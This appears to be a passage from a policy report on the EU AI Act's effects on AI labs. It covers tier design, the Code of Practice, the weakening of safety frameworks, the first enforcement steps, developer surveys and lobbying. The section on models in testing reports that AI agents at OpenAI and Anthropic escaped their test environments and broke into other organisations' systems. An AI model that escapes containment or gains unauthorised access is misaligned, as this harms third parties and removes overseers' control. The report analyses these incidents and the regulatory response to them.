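A general model becomes part of a high-risk system when somebody gives it a high-risk purpose. Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the one its provider states in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. Suppose a school buys an ordinary chatbot subscription and lets the chatbot grade final essays. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating what pupils have learned. If the lab never offered the chatbot for that use, the school has changed the chatbot's intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Few schools have the staff to meet the duties that will come with that role. A company can also become the provider by putting its own name on an existing high-risk system or substantially modifying one.

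Usage policies help labs avoid those duties. OpenAI's October 2025 policies forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. The areas include education, employment, critical infrastructure, essential government services, migration, law enforcement and the safety components of products, and they closely resemble the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. OpenAI also includes its usage policies in the resources it offers customers preparing for the Act. The resemblance suggests that its lawyers had the Act in mind, but some of the restrictions are older. OpenAI's 2023 policies already ruled out using its models for government decisions on migration and asylum, when the Act was still a proposal.

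OpenAI's clause protects the company less than it may appear to, because it still allows high-risk uses. A recruiter can rank candidates with OpenAI's models as long as a person reviews the decisions. A flat ban would free OpenAI from the duty to help such customers comply, but it would also turn away business in recruitment, banking and education. The human review requirement has some value, because the Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems anyway.

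### Designing around a tier

Yew and colleagues describe several designs that could move a product into a lighter tier, or out of the Act, without making it safer.

A company could try to escape the Act's scope by adding a layer of conventional software. For example, an AI system might tag job applications, and a simple program with fixed rules would then convert the tags into a ranking. The company could argue that the ranking comes from ordinary software, which the Act does not cover. It could also run the AI outside the EU and have an employee there read the output before deciding about someone in Europe. The Act's preamble anticipates systems that operate abroad for use in Europe, so a court might still apply the Act in that case.

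Exemptions are less useful to a company that sells AI for sensitive uses. Publishing a system under an open-source licence does not exempt it from the high-risk or transparency duties. A firm could classify work as research while expecting some of the results to end up in products, but it would lose the research exemption once it sold such a product.

A frontier lab has most to gain from moving a product into a category with fewer legal duties. Yew and colleagues use education as their case study. A company can describe its assistant as general-purpose, with teaching as one of many uses, and reach the same schools with fewer duties than a specialised grading product would have. They cite Anthropic among the companies that may already be doing this. The suspicion is weaker than it sounds, because the Act does not treat every educational product as high-risk. An AI tutor that explains fractions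 is outside the high-risk tier, but one that marks pupils' answers and uses the results to decide what they study next is probably inside it. To check the suspicion, an outsider would therefore need to compare the uses a company advertises with the uses its terms exclude.

The lab's customers also have a reason to keep changes small. A business can adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on the business's own examples, or by writing detailed instructions into every request. The results may be similar, but a business that only writes instructions can more easily argue that it has not substantially modified the system and so has not become its provider. If the lab also defines its intended uses narrowly, each can say the other is responsible. Yew and colleagues find a precedent under the GDPR, where Microsoft argued that schools, as controllers, were responsible for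 telling students about their data.

Most of these designs remain hypotheses, and some would leave no trace that an outsider could find.

Smaller companies may end up in the wrong tier. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 online tools that tell developers which duties apply to them. They tested the eight tools that use questionnaires on six imaginary systems, including CV-screening software and an email spam filter, and collected 48 reports. Many reports gave a plausible risk label without establishing whether the user was a provider or merely used someone else's system. The recommendations often repeated the law without specifying who should do what. Tao and colleagues warn that such tools may give a false sense of compliance. A lab's terms can therefore pass duties to companies that do not know they have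 them.

### What postponement did to preparation

There is little direct evidence of how companies used the extra time for high-risk systems. The most popular of the 12 compliance checkers had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, the month in which legislators agreed on the postponement, so some interest in the high-risk rules remained. The figure gives little information about how many visitors were companies, and none about what they did after the amendment passed.

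The marking duty gives a better idea of how labs respond to a postponement. Its deadline for systems already on the market moved much less, to 2 December 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI both finished marking within weeks of it. Anthropic marked its new models from the start, but on 23 September its published list still showed Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 without a text watermark. Desyatirikov found both listed as marked by 8 November. OpenAI, whose ChatGPT also qualified for the extension, announced its watermark in October and activated it in November, according to Le Monde's reporting, cited in Clubic's *L’UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA*.

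Some of the late work is also less thorough. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six older models may not reliably mark their text if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. If companies treat the high-risk duties the same way, redesigned recruitment tools will start to appear in the second half of 2027, and redesigned AI in medical devices and other regulated products will follow about eight months later.

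## Safety duties for the largest models and the first enforcement steps

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models already apply, and the Commission can enforce them, whereas the high-risk duties have been postponed. Users would notice little of the safety work required for the most powerful models, but labs publish safety policies and test results, so outsiders can compare those from before and after the duties began.

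### How large is 10^25?

A large lab can reach the AI Act's threshold for systemic-risk models, 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, within days. For example, 20,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would together perform 2 × 10^19 a second and reach the threshold in 500,000 seconds, or just under six days. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data from one another, and at 40% of full speed they would take about two weeks. With 100,000 chips at full speed, it would take less than 28 hours.

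Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold by mid-2025. In theory, a lab could avoid the safety duties by training a smaller model. There is no public evidence that a frontier lab has done this, and the known smaller training runs have better explanations. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek trained V3 with about a third of the threshold amount of computing power. But DeepSeek had few advanced chips because of American export controls, and it told the Garante that European law did not apply to it. Epoch AI also concluded that OpenAI used less computing power for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because additional training after the main stage was giving better returns. OpenAI had committed itself to the EU's safety rules by then, so it was unlikely to be trying to avoid them.

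A lab would gain little by staying under the threshold. It would save the cost of testing and documentation that most frontier labs already did, but it would have to compete with models trained on many times more computing power. The count also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, so a lab cannot stay under the threshold by dividing one large run into several small ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to the same duties.

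The count leaves out the computing power a model uses when it answers questions. Models now often perform better when they work through a problem at length before answering, so a model below the 10^25 threshold today may be more capable than a 2023 model above it.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The AI Act's duties for model providers are short and general, and the Code of Practice turns them into specific tasks. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it three weeks before the duties began. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models.

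Under the transparency chapter, a lab fills in a standard form about its model, including its training data and the computing power and energy it used. The copyright chapter requires a written policy. A lab's web crawlers must not bypass paywalls and must follow website owners' instructions. According to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), providers use an AI Office template for the public summary of training data that the AI Act requires.

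The safety chapter starts with a safety and security framework, in which the lab explains how it will identify risks, how much risk it will accept and what it will do when a model approaches that limit. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists four risks that every framework must cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

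The lab must test each model for these risks and send the AI Office a report when it releases the model. It must also use independent outside evaluators, unless it cannot find qualified ones or can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compares several labs' policies with the Code. It says signatories must base decisions to develop, release and use a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. Labs have a lot of discretion because they decide what counts as acceptable.

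Labs have to report incidents to the AI Office. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the deadlines as five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. There is no obvious deadline for reporting a model that behaves in unintended ways but causes no measurable harm.

### Who signed, and why

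The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French lab Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. The list includes no major Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu.

Anthropic said the Code advanced the transparency, safety and accountability it had long supported. The company also had a commercial reason to sign, because it already had one of the industry's most detailed safety policies and the Code required its rivals to write similar ones. Google signed despite warning that the rules could slow releases in Europe and expose trade secrets.

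Meta objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act, PPC Land reported. xAI said it supported the safety chapter but called the copyright provisions an overreach. This difference fits the economic theory, since copyright rules affect the choice of training data while safety tests mostly add work at the end of development.

The Chinese developers have published no comparable explanations. Several of them let anyone download their models, and the AI Act exempts such models from most documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. A developer whose downloadable model was trained with fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations would therefore gain little from signing.

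A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the law, since the Code is only one way of showing compliance. Refusing may also bring more scrutiny. When the Commission sent its first questions about safety in August 2026, it left out some providers because it had already been in close contact with them.

### New duties or existing practice?

Some AI companies had safety frameworks before the AI Act imposed safety duties on them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. In May 2024, before the Act had entered into force, companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish such frameworks, and twelve eventually did. The Code's drafters therefore had existing policies to work from.

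| Duty under the Code | What it requires | Practice at leading labs before July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | A standard form, including training data, computing power and energy use | Public descriptions of models, with little about the data |
| Copyright policy | Respect for opt-outs, no crawling behind paywalls, a contact for complaints | Some opt-outs, such as OpenAI's option to block its crawler |
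| Safety framework | Limits on acceptable risk, reviewed at least once a year | Twelve companies had frameworks, of varying detail |
| Risk evaluation before release | Tests for four risks and a report to the AI Office | Routine at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, less so elsewhere |
| Outside evaluators | Independent tests, with limited exceptions | Some tests, when the lab chose to allow them |
| Incident reports | Notice to the AI Office within days | No regular reporting to an authority |

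The table suggests that the law mostly wrote down what the most careful labs were already doing, so it should have had its largest effect on less careful labs. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing a safety report. At the end of that month it announced that it would sign the safety chapter, and on 20 August it published both a report on Grok 4 and a new risk management framework. The timing is consistent with the law having prompted these steps, but researchers at rival labs had also publicly criticised the missing report, and xAI had promised at Seoul to produce a framework.

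The new reporting duty also seems to have changed how the leading labs behave. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about security incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Without European rules, companies based in San Francisco would have had little reason to do so.

OpenAI provides the most direct evidence that the law led a lab to write a document. The company says its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of several AI laws, including the Code and a Californian act. OpenAI (2026) added that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices that went beyond the law. The new document therefore shows that the law affected what OpenAI writes down and for whom, but it is weak evidence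 that the law changed which tests OpenAI runs.

The document a company publishes for the EU is only a summary of its full safety and security framework. Model reports also go to the AI Office, which does not have to publish them. A lab could therefore have improved its testing considerably without outsiders being able to tell.

### Scores for the safety frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve companies' documents against 65 criteria. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that advocates stricter risk management. They took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, not from the Code. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 54%.

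The low scores partly reflect a strict standard, but the gaps matter because the Code covers several of them. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which a lab should do before it judges a model under the Code. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits. The Code requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing and checking systemic risks. If labs follow the Code, their later frameworks should score better on these points.

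Signing the Code did not guarantee a detailed framework. Cohere signed and ranked last, though the safety chapter does not bind companies without a systemic-risk model.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, used the Code more directly in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary lab. The framework draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on what existing policies had in common, which suggests that the Code is more specific than ordinary industry practice. But neither the Future of Life Institute's comparison nor METR's template includes scores that show how far the labs moved after August 2025.

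### Commitments before and after August 2025

In *Silent Revision* (2026), Zhu, a researcher at Oxford, compared twelve revisions of seven companies' frameworks with the versions they replaced, sentence by sentence. Zhu traced 710 commitments and recorded whether each one had become stronger or weaker, had disappeared or was new. Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to a document or section where they carried less force.

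Zhu divided the revisions at January 2026, when the Californian act took effect. August 2025, when the EU's duties began, is a more useful dividing line for the AI Act. By a rough calculation from Zhu's figures, 78 of the 90 changes to existing commitments (87%) in the three revisions before August 2025 weakened them, compared with 152 of 217 (70%) in the nine later revisions. This is a modest improvement at best, since almost all of the earlier changes came from two documents. After a year under the new duties, companies were still weakening their commitments more often than strengthening them.

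The nine later revisions also added 141 commitments, but 57 of these are in one revision by Meta, which had refused to sign the Code. Meta still had to obey the AI Act and the Californian act, so those laws may have prompted its additions. But the additions do count against the idea that signing the Code made companies promise more.

Some changes weaken a framework by making it harder to check. Google DeepMind once defined a danger level partly by whether AI was doubling the pace of research compared with 2020–2024. A later version removed the doubling and the dates and referred only to "historical rates", though the company announced that it had sharpened its definitions.

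Zhu used Claude models for much of the classification, and nobody else checked the results by hand. Different models agreed closely on whether a commitment had become weaker, but much less on whether the company had announced the change clearly, so Zhu's estimate that 64% of changes were "silent" is less reliable. Under a looser definition, the estimate falls to 30%.

Anthropic loosened its policy the most. In earlier versions, the company promised to pause if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the unilateral pause commitments. Zhu counted 56 commitments that were weakened, removed or relocated, 26 that were new and only four that were strengthened. Anthropic explained at length why it had changed its approach, but did not list every change.

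The AI Act did not prevent this. Under the Code, Anthropic still has to hold back a model if it judges the risk unacceptable, but the company writes the test itself and can revise it. The lab must give its reasons for a revision in a changelog and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days, but the Code does not require it to keep an earlier promise.

A weaker document does not prove that a company tests less, because labs learn which procedures are useful and some commitments become obsolete. A lab may also break a strong promise or do more than a vague one requires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outsiders have done few assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because there are no standardised external audits.

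### California's competing influence

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers much of the same ground as the Code, so a change a lab made in 2026 could be a response to either.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Safety framework | Goes to the AI Office; the public may get only a summary | Large developers must publish it |
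| Changes to the framework | Changelog, with the update sent within five business days | New text and justification published within 30 days |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The 20,000 chips that reach the European threshold in six days would take 58 days to reach California's. Most frontier labs have clusters large enough to reach both.

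The public documents probably exist more because of California law than because of the Code, which lets a lab send most of its paperwork to regulators privately. In December 2025 Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework and named SB 53 as the law that required it. Zhu found that the framework's promise to publish changes within 30 days follows the Californian text almost word for word. OpenAI wrote one document for both laws, which takes less work than writing two and supports the prediction that safety work will not differ by region.

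Siegmann and Anderljung expected California to borrow from the AI Act. SB 53 resembles the Code, but both also resemble the policies labs had been publishing since 2023, so the similarity is poor evidence that European rules spread to California. It does mean a lab could no longer avoid these duties by leaving Europe.

SB 53 may also give companies a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues note that a lab can be fined for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. A specific promise therefore carries a legal risk that a vague one does not. Anthropic loosened its policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but the law may not have been the reason, since Anthropic keeps its legal commitments in the separate compliance framework.

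### The first information requests

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Eight days later, a regulation entered into force that sets out how the Commission evaluates models and conducts proceedings that may end in a fine.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but journalists had already reported the requests on 26 August.

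In one of two sets of questions, the Commission required some developers of the most advanced models to explain their safety measures, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which is based on an interview with the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. The Commission asked how they protect a model from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It did not name the companies.

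More than 30 companies had to explain how they follow EU copyright rules. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) places them in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Mondaq, they had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. So a year after the duty to publish a summary began, dozens of companies had apparently not met it. Some may not have been late, because providers have until August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025. Even so, this suggests that the duty had limited effect outside the largest labs while it was not enforced.

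If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and can fine the company if it ignores that too. The AI Office has few people for this work. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that the Office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

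Before its formal powers took effect, the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months, and the company agreed in June 2026 to share it, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Anthropic may have wanted to settle the matter before the Commission could compel it, though the timing is the only evidence for this.

### Do the rules apply to models in testing?

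In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed these requests on 14 October. That day Virkkunen confirmed in Dublin that the Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models, but she did not name the recipients.

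The companies can argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers these events. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to testing and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible in its case was an internal research model that it never released (The Next Web, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

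A Commission official answered that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. OpenAI's agent had entered the systems of Hugging Face, which has European customers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

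This argument is appealing as policy but awkward in law, because providers' duties depend on a model being placed on the market, and an escaped agent has not been offered to anyone. The Commission has a better argument in the Act's requirement that providers of systemic-risk models assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies could reply that this duty covers only the development of models they have already released, and that the exemption would otherwise mean little.

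Soares reports that two OpenAI models powered the agent, so the argument about an unreleased model may cover only one of them. The exemption would be weaker for Anthropic if the models under test were already on sale, because it applies only to testing before release. Both companies signed the Code, which requires them to manage risks throughout a model's life, but the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the law's reach.

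If the exemption covers these cases, a lab can run its strongest models internally for months while owing few duties in Europe. If it does not, a lab could owe duties for a model it never intended to sell, and staying out of the EU market would protect a company less than it does now.

According to Bloomberg, the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies to its requests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* says those replies arrived on 24 November. Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found a breach. As of early December, it had not fined any lab under the AI Act or ordered one to change a model.

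### OpenAI's new containment rules

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes stricter rules for the company's own research. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It has introduced safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough.

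| Date in 2026 | The Commission | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| July | Hears about the incident from OpenAI | Discloses the incident |
| 2 August | Gains enforcement powers | |
| 18 August | | Announces a two-week pause of some training |
| 24 August | Sends its first information requests | |
| 20 September to 1 October | | Pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| October | Sends OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents | |
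| November | Receives replies | Describes its new rules |

The Commission's questions came before the new rules and match them closely. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. But the lab's agents had just broken into another company's systems, so it had to deal with containment whether or not a regulator asked about it. The incident can explain both the questions and the rules, so the questions may not have led to the rules.

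OpenAI also announced the first pause six days before the Commission sent any requests, and the second pause ended before the October requests. The Commission's new powers could still have encouraged the company to act quickly, since it knew in July that a fine would soon be possible.

Pressure in the United States was also strong in those months. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents from both companies on 14 October, according to Bot Mutiny. A non-profit sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and members of Congress proposed requiring a way to shut models down.

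The AI Act's influence is easier to see in OpenAI's text watermark, which is on by default only in the EU, than in the containment rules, which govern research that serves every market. The containment rules also concern the testing phase, where the Commission says it does not enforce the AI Act, so a direct legal obligation is unlikely to explain them.

The Commission has asked both companies how they changed their risk assessments after the incidents. Their answers are confidential, but formal proceedings could make some of the reasoning public. If a lab offers commitments and the Commission makes them binding, observers will be able to compare them with the measures the lab had already taken on its own.

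## What developers say: surveys, interviews, investor filings and lobbying

The labs' answers to the Commission are confidential, but developers also talk about regulation to researchers, investors and lawmakers. Their incentives differ with the audience. An engineer filling in an anonymous questionnaire gains little by blaming a regulator. A company selling shares has to warn buyers about risks, and a company writing to the European Commission usually wants a rule changed.

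### Surveys of developers and other firms

In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) surveyed people who build or commission AI systems and found that legal concerns came last among the reasons for dropping AI projects. They had first sorted possible reasons into six categories, based on a review of academic papers, journalism and industry reports. The legal category covered AI laws, data protection, industry-specific rules, copyright, liability, unclear guidance and the worry that a system would count as too high-risk.

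Recruitment through LinkedIn, Slack, mailing lists and workshops produced 28 usable responses, which described 17 troubled projects. Organisations had abandoned 12 of these and continued the other five, which respondents thought should have ended too.

| Reason | Survey (17 projects) | Public incidents (91 systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulties in development | 14 | 23 |
| Organisational problems | 9 | 10 |
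| Lack of resources | 9 | 4 |
| Objections or feedback from those affected | 8 | 45 |
| Ethical concerns | 3 | 81 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 1 | 37 |

The one project with legal concerns was a language-model tool to help software engineers with infrastructure. That respondent ticked all six categories, so the law was not the only problem in any of the 17 cases.

The respondents were anonymous and had no obvious reason to hide a legal obstacle, so their answers are fairly credible, but the sample is weak. Even if the 12 abandoned projects were a random selection, one legal case among them would be compatible with a true share of up to about 38%. The projects were also far from the frontier. The closest was an in-house language model meant to compete with the AI industry's models, and its developers lacked computing power and data.

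The last column of the table comes from a crowdsourced database of AI incidents and controversies. Chappidi and Singh selected 91 systems that organisations had abandoned, 85% of them after release. Legal concerns contributed to about 40% of these cases. Regulators seldom hear about projects that teams drop in the first month, so the law may influence decisions to withdraw products more than decisions to build them. The database also collects scandals, in which critics are likely to cite a law.

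Neither count includes products that companies changed and kept. Chappidi and Singh left out HireVue's recruitment software, for example, because the company removed its facial analysis and kept selling the rest. If European law mostly leads companies to adapt their products, a count of abandoned systems will miss most of the law's effect.

Organisations also choose which reasons to make public. When Stanford University took down Alpaca, a language model that critics had accused of spreading misinformation, a university spokesperson mentioned only the cost of running it. Most of the survey's respondents knew of no formal process for deciding whether to build a system, so many organisations may have no written record to compare with the public explanation.

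ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, and the Technical University of Berlin studied the GDPR's effect on German companies. *How Stricter Data Protection Regulations Impact Innovation in Firms* uses a representative annual survey of manufacturers and business services firms. In the survey, 35% of firms said that the GDPR had made innovation harder, and 5% said that it had made innovation easier. Among banks and insurers, 59% reported a hindrance and 11% a help. Firms with more than 1,000 employees were especially likely to report a hindrance.

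The researchers also separated the products the firms sold into those new to the market and those new only to the firm, which are usually improvements on existing products.

| Firm's view of the GDPR | Change in turnover share of products new only to the firm | Change in turnover share of products new to the market |
|---|---|---|
| Made innovation harder | +0.9 percentage points | −0.6 percentage points |
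| Made innovation easier | +3.3 percentage points | −1.5 percentage points |

Firms that welcomed the GDPR shifted further away from products new to the market than firms that complained about it. A firm's opinion of a law is therefore a poor guide to how the law changes its products. ZEW suggests that reworking existing products to comply used up money meant for new ones, and that some firms held back radical ideas until they knew how authorities would apply the rules. The figures cover only 2018 to 2020, and the pandemic may have affected those for 2020. Frontier labs compete on new models, so they have less room than a German insurer to fall back on small improvements.

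Surveys about the AI Act mostly record expectations, because its high-risk duties have not started. In 2022 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, asked 113 European AI start-ups about the proposed law. Half thought it would slow AI innovation in Europe, and 16% were considering giving up AI or moving out of the EU. A third expected their systems to count as high-risk, whereas the Commission had estimated 5–15% across the market. Some of these founders were probably worried about duties that would never apply to them. Such fears can still change what a start-up builds, but saying in a survey that a company might leave the EU does not commit it to leaving.

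### What Anthropic and SpaceX told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October 2026. The cover carries the standard notices that the information is incomplete and that the SEC has not judged its accuracy. Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

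Companies warn investors about new rules because US law requires them to describe the material risks of buying their shares, and investors can sue if the filing leaves out something important. Adding a risk takes one paragraph, but omitting one that later materialises can lead to an expensive lawsuit, so lawyers include events that the company neither expects nor plans for. A warning in a prospectus that new rules could force changes to a model therefore doesn't show that the company has decided to change anything. A plan would have a date and a budget. Meta, for example, announced that it would start training on Europeans' posts on 27 May 2025.

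In *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*, Raimonde quotes Blaine Townsend of the asset manager Bailard, who wants more from environmental disclosure than "risk factors written to protect against liability".

Anthropic's warnings about regulation are broad. NDTV Profit's summary of one warning, which does not single out Europe, is that AI laws are changing quickly across jurisdictions, making development, deployment and commercial use uncertain. *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) paraphrases another, that stricter rules in the United States and other Western jurisdictions may let competitors in less regulated regions innovate and grow faster. Companies that want lighter rules use the same argument, but Anthropic has supported several safety laws and may still expect them to put it at a disadvantage.

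Anthropic also warned that it might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". In the passage that The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes, the cause is a capability that the company discovers only after release, though the same words could describe an order under the AI Act.

The statements about past events are more informative, because investors can check them and a company should know its own history. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report, gives Anthropic's account of the June withdrawal of Fable and Mythos under American export controls. That withdrawal is the clearest example of a government forcing a frontier model off the market, and it resulted from American rather than EU rules.

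SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed the EU's AI Act in its listing prospectus as a particular source of risk for xAI, alongside laws in California and New York, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). In a draft of the prospectus, SpaceX warned that inquiries such as the Irish Data Protection Commission's into Grok's sexualised images could lead to "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past", according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

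The last six words of the warning are stronger evidence than the rest because they report something that happened. They probably refer to Indonesia and Malaysia blocking Grok in January 2026. SpaceX's lawyers evidently thought investors should know about lost markets, which fits the prediction that firms take such losses seriously, but those blocks were outside Europe.

### What companies asked lawmakers for

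Anthropic listed its contacts with policymakers among its risks because its public positions on regulation could bring a political backlash, CNA reported. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated in 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, a third more than in 2023. Meta spent the most, about €10 million. These figures cover lobbying on all digital laws, not just those on AI.

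Threats made during lobbying deserve the most doubt. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London that the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he wrote that it had no plans to leave. OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint 2.0* (2026) lists Germany among the company's largest business markets outside the United States and describes projects with several European governments.

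In September 2024, three months after pausing its plan to train on Europeans' posts, Meta published an open letter with the heads of other companies, including Spotify and Ericsson. They complained that data protection authorities had created uncertainty about which data companies could use for AI, and asked for quick, clear and consistent decisions that would allow training on European data. This fits Meta's decision to wait for a common European position before training.

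The best-known request was to "stop the clock" on the AI Act. On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French lab Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the Act's main duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models by two years. The Commission refused the next day, but in November it proposed a pause for high-risk systems.

OpenAI's Blueprint followed in January 2026 with 17 recommendations, most of them on skills, computing infrastructure and the wider use of AI. They include vouchers to help small businesses adopt AI, which would also bring OpenAI customers. The company called simplification through the Omnibus "essential", welcomed the easier timetable for "local players" and wanted a high bar for new laws. It proposed a one-year effort to align definitions and thresholds across the EU's digital laws, and wanted countries to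 recognise one another's AI safety tests so that labs would not have to repeat them.

| Request | Who made it | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year pause for high-risk duties | Petition of July 2025 | Postponed by 16 months for sensitive uses and 12 for regulated products |
| Two-year pause for general-purpose models | Petition of July 2025 | No pause; duties began on 2 August 2025 |
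| Clear permission to train on European data | Meta and others | Guidance from data protection authorities in December 2024; GDPR amendment still under negotiation |
| Aligned definitions across digital laws | OpenAI | Not part of the AI Omnibus; OpenAI proposed it for a separate review |
| A high bar for new rules | OpenAI | The AI Omnibus added two bans |

The petitioners got two-thirds of the delay they wanted for sensitive uses and half for regulated products, but no delay to the rules for general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier labs. The AI Omnibus therefore mainly benefited companies that make recruitment software or medical devices. Mistral signed the Code of Practice the same summer it asked for a pause, so its request did not mean it was unable to comply.

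It is hard to say how much the petition contributed to the postponement. The technical standards were late, as the legislators said. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had called for a pause in June 2025, before the companies did, and the US government was pressing the EU to relax its digital rules. The companies may have persuaded the Commission, or it may soon have needed a postponement anyway.

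### Why lobbying confuses cause and effect

In the economic theory, a company takes the rule as given and picks the cheapest response, but a company can also lobby to change the rule. In the invented example of the assistant with a memory, the cheapest response cost €60 million. If the lab can spend €5 million on lobbying for a 20% chance that legislators drop the requirement before it builds anything, the expected saving is €12 million, which is more than the lobbying costs even though it will probably fail.

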